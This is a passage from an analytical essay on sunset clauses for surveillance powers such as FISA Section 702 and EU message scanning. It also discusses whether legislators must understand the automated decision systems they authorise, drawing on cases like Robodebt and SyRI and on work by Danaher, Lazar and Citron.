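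In April 2026 House leaders failed to pass renewals of five years and eighteen months, and Congress passed a short extension to the end of the month (Michigan Public (2026)). The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year version that stiffened criminal penalties for misuse and required the FBI to give written reasons for searches, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). To pass it, House leaders had agreed to attach a ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate majority leader said would not pass (CyberScoop). A second short extension ran to 12 June. On 11 June the House rejected another by 198 to 218, with nineteen Republicans and nearly all Democrats voting against it (*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026)).

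Part of the reason was who would be in charge of the system, not how it worked. Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and housing finance official, to lead the intelligence community temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Members who had trusted earlier officials with the power did not trust their successors. An end date lets a legislature respond to such a change, which no technical evaluation would have detected.

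FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but surveillance under it continued. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already issued stay valid until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, a month before the statute was then due to end, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that they would need a court order for each target.

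This leaves Congress about nine months to negotiate, but supporters of the power have tried to act quickly. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that in November some members wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits in January, when a Democratic majority would probably demand reforms. More than 25 civil society groups objected to renewing the power without a proper debate. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant rule for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

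### Eleven end dates

Leaving out the short extensions, the four powers have produced eleven decisions about an end date:

| Power | End date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| French intelligence algorithms | End of 2018 | Extended unchanged |
| | End of 2020 | Extended unchanged |
| | End of 2021 | Made permanent, with web addresses added |
| | 1 July 2028 (newer purposes only) | Moved to 2029, with organised crime added |
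| French camera software | 31 March 2025 | Lapsed, later revived until the end of 2027 |
| EU message scanning | 3 August 2024 | Extended with little change |
| | 3 April 2026 | Lapsed, revived in July without encrypted messages |
| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Renewed unchanged |
| | End of 2017 | Renewed with modest limits |
| | End of 2023 | Renewed with 56 changes, some limiting the power and some widening it |
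| | April 2026 | Lapsed in June, but collection continues |

Lawmakers renewed a power four times with little or no change and twice with modest or substantial amendments. They made one power permanent and widened it, and they extended and widened another. Three powers lapsed, but one has since come back much as it was and another in a narrower form.

Four powers are a small sample, and all concern security or crime, where pressure to renew is probably strongest. Even the three lapses happened for reasons other than performance. A procedural rule ended the French camera experiment, and the other two powers lapsed over privacy and, in the American case, also distrust of the people in charge.

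### Why renewal usually wins

By the time a power comes up for renewal, an agency has usually built something around it. The American government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That makes ending the power sound reckless, although the figure doesn't show how much the agencies would lose under a warrant rule, which concerns only searches for Americans. France's intelligence services had spent eighteen months on each algorithm. Few officials like to tell a minister that a project was a waste, even though the money and effort can't be recovered and so are strictly no reason to continue.

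Members also face more blame for ending a power than for renewing it. If they end it and an attack follows, or an abuser goes undetected, opponents can point to the vote. The people whom a system wrongly flags are scattered and often don't know they were flagged.

Missing data help those who want to continue the system, even though a sunset clause is supposed to put the burden of proof on them. In France and the EU, governments treated the lack of clear results as a reason to allow more time. The agency that runs the system often controls the data as well, so it loses nothing if the data are incomplete.

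Expiry gave members leverage when a large enough group wanted the power in a narrower form and was prepared to see it lapse. The European Parliament had such a group in March 2026, and so did the House of Representatives in June. The French parliament didn't, since its majority supported the technology at every stage. Leverage also depends on what happens after the law expires. The EU rule stopped applying at once, and the institutions agreed on a new one in about three months. Section 702 surveillance already had a year of court approval, and Congress still hasn't settled the matter.

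### A stricter sunset clause

Most of these weaknesses come from how the clauses were written, so a legislature could fix some of them when it first grants a power.

A legislature could begin by writing the measures of success into the act. Suppose the French parliament had required in 2023 that at least a third of the alerts in each category be worth acting on. At SNCF, 21 of 270 alerts about abandoned objects (8%) met that description, so that use would have ended, while detecting people entering forbidden areas might have passed. Members would then have voted only on the uses that met the standard. Choosing the fraction is a political decision, and it is easier to make honestly before anyone has a result to defend.

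Someone other than the agency should then do the measuring, and finish before the government can table a renewal. Under that timing, the Commission would have had to wait three weeks for its own report before making its 2023 proposal to extend message scanning. The measuring needn't be expensive. In the hypothetical welfare system with the low threshold, 14% of flags are correct. An evaluator who rechecked 400 randomly chosen flagged cases could estimate that share to within about three and a half percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 10%.

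If the figures don't arrive, the power should end without a vote. That would give the agency a strong reason to collect them. But it may also harm people who aren't at fault. If a police force failed to send in statistics, a company could lose its permission to scan, and children could lose whatever protection scanning gives them. For the EU rule, it would be fairer to apply this to each provider separately, so that a company that didn't publish its error rate would lose its exemption and the others would keep theirs.

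An abrupt end can also do damage, so a short wind-down makes sense. The act should set a fixed limit on its length, perhaps 90 days, and apply that limit to every authorisation still running. Otherwise an agency can obtain a year's approval shortly before the deadline, as happened with Section 702.

A power should come back to the legislature before its sunset date if the system changes materially. The French parliament considered a modest version of this in 2026. The Assemblée nationale wanted an algorithm whose parameters had changed significantly to go through the full procedure for a new one, which gives the CNCTR 30 or 45 days to examine it. The Sénat's law committee removed the rule, arguing that it would cause confusion and that the intelligence services had to be able to make minor changes quickly. It instead gave the CNCTR seven days for renewals, and the final act followed the committee's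 version.

The committee had a point, because "significant" is hard to apply. A list of specific changes would be clearer. The act could require a new vote if officials add a purpose or a category of data, replace written rules with a learned model, or raise the expected number of people flagged by more than half. Officials could still correct errors and update indicators without a new vote.

Renewal votes take up parliamentary time. If each of the 433 AI systems that Dutch public bodies reported to the Netherlands Court of Audit in 2024 needed a vote every three years, the House would face about 144 a year, and most would pass without debate. Strict sunsets are worth the trouble for a few powers that affect people's income, liberty or privacy on a large scale. For routine systems, a review clause and an auditor would be enough.

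## Do lawmakers need to understand what they authorise?

Lawmakers authorise a great deal that they don't understand, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their votes meaningless. Few could explain how a medicine acts on the body, how a central bank forecasts inflation or what keeps a nuclear reactor from overheating, yet legislatures have passed laws on all three. If lawmakers can validly consent in those cases, they should also be able to when they authorise a fraud model they don't understand. Briefings, impact assessments and renewal votes might still improve the law, but members could validly consent without them.

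Experts don't always know how these things work either, which makes the objection stronger. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works, because trials show that it is effective. A legislator who insists on knowing a learned model's decision rule seems to hold software to a stricter standard than drugs.

### Delegation as a contract

One theory in political science explains this kind of delegation by treating a statute as a contract that the legislature writes under uncertainty, with an agent who will know more than it does. *Delegating Powers* (1999), by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, argues that Congress weighs the effort of working out a policy in its own committees against the risk that an agency will drift from what members want. On this account, a legislature's lack of knowledge is an ordinary reason to delegate.

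In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan asked how much detail legislatures put into statutes. As Hall and Miler (2008) summarise this line of work, legislatures write specific statutes selectively, to limit officials' discretion when they doubt that those officials will later follow their wishes.

In an invented example, a legislature wants every household to receive the housing support it needs. A flat amount written into the statute would typically miss a household's need by £30. Officials who assess each household could work out the exact amount, but they are stingier than the legislature and always pay £20 too little. Models of this kind usually square the errors so that large ones count for more, which gives a loss of 900 for the flat amount and 400 for delegation. The legislature should therefore delegate, even though its members couldn't assess households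 themselves.

If the officials use software that adds random errors of typically £25, the total rises by 625 (25 squared) from 400 to 1,025, which is worse than the flat amount's 900. To see this, members need the £30, £20 and £25 figures, none of which describes how the software works. But a member who doesn't know the £25 figure can't tell whether delegating is a good idea.

The legislature also has to find out afterwards what its agent is doing. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols", in which members routinely check an agency's work for problems, from "fire alarms", in which members respond to complaints from citizens and interest groups. Relying on alarms takes less effort, and it need not mean that Congress has given up control. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point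 that routine oversight takes time and wins few votes, whereas responding to an alarm makes headlines.

Scholars disagree about whether this is enough. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe the two sides in *Learning from Oversight*. Some assume that expert officials will mislead legislators, so delegating amounts to abdicating. Others point to how much oversight there is and assume it keeps the problem in check. Hall and Miler add that researchers know far less about when individual members step in. In the Robodebt case, claimants, a tribunal member and a Senate committee raised the alarm, but the government carried on.

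### What the laws on medicines, money and reactors settled

The members who passed those laws didn't know the science, but they settled how somebody would check the results.

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the US Congress required drug makers to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. Members did not need to understand pharmacology to require evidence and specify what kind. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to keep prices stable and lets the Treasury define what that means, currently 2% inflation. Anyone can compare the inflation rate with the target. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can direct the Bank's policy, but its order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and can shut a plant down.

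The SyRI legislation had no comparable standard, target or independent reviewer. The comparison with other expert fields therefore doesn't fully support the objection. It supports only the narrower claim that lawmakers can authorise something without knowing how it works if they have made sure that someone will find out whether it works and can stop it if it doesn't.

That leaves open whether automated systems are harder to check than drugs, interest rates and reactors. Critics have offered four reasons to think so.

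### When nobody can read the rule

The legal philosopher John Danaher uses the word *algocracy* for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. His paper *The Threat of Algocracy* takes an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts and applies it to software. If some decisions are better than others no matter who makes them, and some people are better at identifying the better ones, it seems to follow that those people should be in charge. Estlund resists this conclusion because power over people has to rest on reasons they can understand and accept. Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.

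Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher doesn't think knowing the purpose is enough when the state exercises coercive power. He argues that people don't need every detail, but they must be able to scrutinise the factors that produce the result.

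Danaher also considers the reply that people already defer to experts. He calls this a compromise that society should overcome if it can, and he fears that data mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But if deference to experts is tolerable as a compromise, deference to software may be too, on good enough terms. Danaher holds that legitimacy depends partly on outcomes, and he argues against resisting automated systems altogether because they bring benefits, such as catching tax evaders. His argument makes opacity a drawback to weigh against those benefits, but doesn't show that a vote for an opaque system is void.

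In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar answers the comparison with medicine more directly. He says people can accept an unexplained treatment because trials measure whether it works, they have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Public bodies that use predictive software often can't offer any of this. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody because software predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

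Welfare fraud falls in between. A claimant and a fraud investigator don't want the same thing, but an investigation can usually establish whether the claimant was cheating. Ministries could therefore test these models much as drug makers test pills, but they often haven't.

In principle, somebody can always read the rules in a rule-based system, but in practice they may be hard to find. *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article by the law professor Danielle Citron on automated decisions in American agencies, reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that appeared in no law. Citron points out that agency heads can't review rules they can't see. Officials who use a general-purpose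 model, by contrast, can read the instruction they gave it, but nobody can tell from that instruction how the model will treat the next case.

### Errors that repeat

An official who misreads a rule harms the people whose cases that official handles, but a programmer who makes the same mistake affects everyone the rule applies to. Colorado's system made up to 11,000 errors a month, according to Citron, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around them. The state took about two years to correct the rule on cancer patients, even though newspapers had reported the error.

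But a badly chosen interest rate affects every borrower with a variable-rate loan, and thalidomide harmed thousands of children. Large-scale error is a familiar risk, and in software it is easier to find and fix, because the same mistake shows up in every test and one correction removes it everywhere. Texas had a similar benefits system. In 2007 reviewers ran six food stamp cases through it and got wrong answers in four. Lawmakers did not have to read any code to know that something was wrong, and that spring the legislature passed a bill requiring the system to comply with federal law.

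Repetition is therefore a reason to test systems before and after a vote, but it gives members no particular reason to study how the systems work. Written rules need only a few test cases, while learned models need many more. General-purpose models are even harder to test because they can answer the same question differently on different days. Several agencies may also depend on one supplier's model, so a single update affects them all. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. Its maker's chief executive could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness.

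### Alarms that nobody can set off

Fire-alarm oversight works only if people know they have been harmed. A patient who feels ill after taking a tablet knows that she took it, and people notice when prices rise. But someone whom investigators visit because of a risk score may think the visit was routine.

Citron gives examples from American airports. Between 2003 and January 2006, more than half of the tens of thousands of "No Fly" list matches identified the wrong person. One airline pilot told a Senate committee that officials had detained him about eighty times. He could tell that something was going on, but international travellers could see neither the terrorism risk score that the government's Automated Targeting System gave them nor the reasons for it. Even people who complain may not succeed, because some of these systems kept no record of how they reached a decision, and officials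 at a hearing tend to assume that the computer is right.

Radiation is the closest parallel, since nobody can feel a small leak, and the United States sends inspectors to its reactors rather than relying on neighbours to complain. So one of the three fields used to argue that lawmakers can relax is instead evidence that invisible harms call for patrols.

This difference applies equally to rule-based systems, learned models and general-purpose AI, because it depends on what officials tell people, not on the technology. Telling people by letter that software selected them would solve part of the problem. But a claimant still would not know that the model flags people of her nationality twice as often as others, which only somebody with all the figures can see.

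### Political choices in the settings

The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) that everyone who uses an automated system takes a position on questions open to reasonable disagreement, such as whether a correlation is good enough evidence without a known cause, and whether it is fair to judge one person by the behaviour of others. Whoever sets a threshold or corrects a model for discrimination has to express an answer to such questions in numbers.

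Programmers can change a policy while translating it into code. Citron explains that this is awkward for the theory of delegation, because programmers have neither the expertise for which legislatures trust agencies nor the authority to make policy. She also warns that agencies may choose cruder policies because they are easier to program.

Drug trials conventionally accept a 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect, a figure no parliament voted for. That convention is public, and statisticians have argued about it for decades, whereas the cut-off in SyRI, the Dutch government's welfare-fraud detection system, was secret, so nobody outside the government could challenge it.

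Binns uses *public reason*, the idea that rules binding everybody must be justifiable by principles all reasonable people can share, to decide which justifications count. A bank that refuses someone a loan would have to justify its data, error rates and threshold by those principles. It couldn't appeal to divine providence or simply declare its own standards final.

This test rules out some bad justifications but does not determine a threshold. Reasonable people who share all the relevant principles could still disagree about how many innocent people a ministry may investigate to catch one more fraudster. Members can vote on this question only if someone tells them it exists.

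| | Rule-based system | Learned model | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can nobody read the rule? | Somebody can, though mistakes may hide in the code | Often true | True |
| Do errors repeat? | Yes, and a few test cases can reveal them | Yes, but finding them takes many cases | Yes, less predictably and perhaps in several agencies at once |
| Are people unable to complain? | Yes, unless officials tell them | Yes, unless officials tell them | Yes, unless officials tell them |
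| Where are the political choices? | Conditions, points and thresholds | Training data, fairness measures and thresholds | Officials' instructions and the supplier's training |

### Is accuracy enough?

Some writers think something could still be missing even if a ministry has measured its system's errors, found them rare and notified everyone the system flags.

Lazar argues that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which resembles consent and is just as doubtful when uninformed. He imagines a town that decides to appoint a hundred special litter constables. A computer secretly picks them at random and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter. The town did decide to appoint constables, but you can't tell whether this person is one, so Lazar concludes that the attempt to grant authority has failed. He adds that a person who lives by horoscopes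 and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. A community that governs itself through processes it can't follow is likewise less self-determining.

Lazar's requirement is milder than the horoscope example suggests. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to establish that officials are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. That takes knowledge of the rules, the evidence and the people responsible, but he expressly doesn't require a detailed technical account of a complex model.

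In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri separates legitimacy from performance, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis if people didn't recognise its authority as rightful. He proposes that public bodies publish stable principles for each system, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a second look. These measures can substitute for explaining every output.

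Abiri, however, is writing about what people believe, and people can be too ready to see a system as legitimate. He cites research in China in which legal form alone made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents, although fair treatment had a larger effect. A parliamentary vote could do the same for a scoring system that nobody had examined. Public acceptance of a system is therefore weak evidence that the members who approved it understood what they were approving. Abiri also warns of rules and consultations that change little in practice.

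Respectability gained this way may not last. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a state that tried to delegate some of its authority over education to an AI system and then couldn't defend the system's decisions through ordinary legal channels, because nobody could explain them. The failure damaged the standing of the delegating institution. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron conclude from such cases that agencies should adopt a tool only when it strengthens the foundations of their legitimacy.

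Caputo suggests that research into the inner workings of AI could eventually let people understand why a system acts as it does better than they can ever understand why an official does. For now, human decisions are easier to explain in one respect, because officials can set out the procedure they followed, the evidence they used and who was entitled to decide, without anyone having to know what went on in their minds.

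### Two standards

These arguments lead to two standards for what members must know. The *rule standard* requires them to understand the conditions, weights and threshold by which the system decides. The *results standard* requires them to understand what the system is for, how often it is wrong and what happens to people when it is, and to keep the power to inspect and stop it.

The rule standard would have exposed Robodebt's averaging, and it is realistic for rule-based systems, whose conditions often fit on a few pages. But a member can know a rule perfectly and still not know its effects. In the invented town that gave points for low water use, somebody could memorise every condition without learning how many of the people flagged were innocent. The standard is hard to meet for learned models, and meeting it is not very informative. Amsterdam's officials could see how each feature contributed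 to Smart Check's scores, and the pilot still surprised them. Nobody can meet the standard for general-purpose AI. A legislature that applied it strictly would have to ban learned models and general-purpose AI, and perhaps most medicines.

The results standard fits the comparison with drugs, money and reactors, and it asks for the figures that mattered in the housing example. Ordinary members could meet it as well as specialists. It has weaknesses too:

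- An overall error rate can look good while the system treats a particular group badly or uses a characteristic that the law forbids. A low figure for the Dutch childcare model would not have revealed that being a foreigner raised a person's score.
- The figures usually come from the body that wants to keep the system.
- Members may never use their power to inspect, for the reasons Fiorina gave.

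The results standard seems the better general test, provided that the error rates cover different groups and someone independent checks them. For rule-based systems, members can also ask for the written rule, and they have no good reason not to, because only the rule will show them whether the software follows the law. For a learned model, they can at least ask which data it uses and what it learned to predict. For general-purpose AI, the results standard has to apply to each task separately.

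### When the answer should be no

Some uses meet neither standard. Suppose an opaque model recommends detaining 200 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and judges follow it every time. Officials can count how many of the 800 released defendants are arrested again, but not how many of the 200 detained would have stayed out of trouble, so anywhere from none to all of the detentions could be wrongful. Legislators who approved this system would know neither how it decides nor how often it is wrong, and a promise of annual reports wouldn't change that.

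*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) would reject such delegation on broader grounds. It uses the idea of a "Non-Delegable Core", which Engin and Hand proposed in 2025, for decisions that are legitimate only if a human has real authority over them. The chain of authorisation has to end with a person. On this view, better performance doesn't help, because it makes a system harder for anyone to second-guess meaningfully. A second AI can't supervise the first either. Caputo, who is much more open to delegation, also suggests reserving some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for humans or for AI under close human direction.

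Refusing automation has drawbacks, as Amsterdam found when it went back to its biased caseworkers. Judges who detain people without software never learn about their wrongful detentions either, and their decisions may be less consistent. Danaher reports, without fully endorsing, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias.

The best reply is that a defendant can challenge a judge's reasons before another judge. This doesn't make the judge more accurate, and a legislature that refuses the model should admit that it may be accepting more mistakes in return for decisions people can contest. It could still allow the software for other purposes. Courts could use the same prediction to decide who gets a text message about the next court date, where the worst result of a mistake is an unnecessary reminder.
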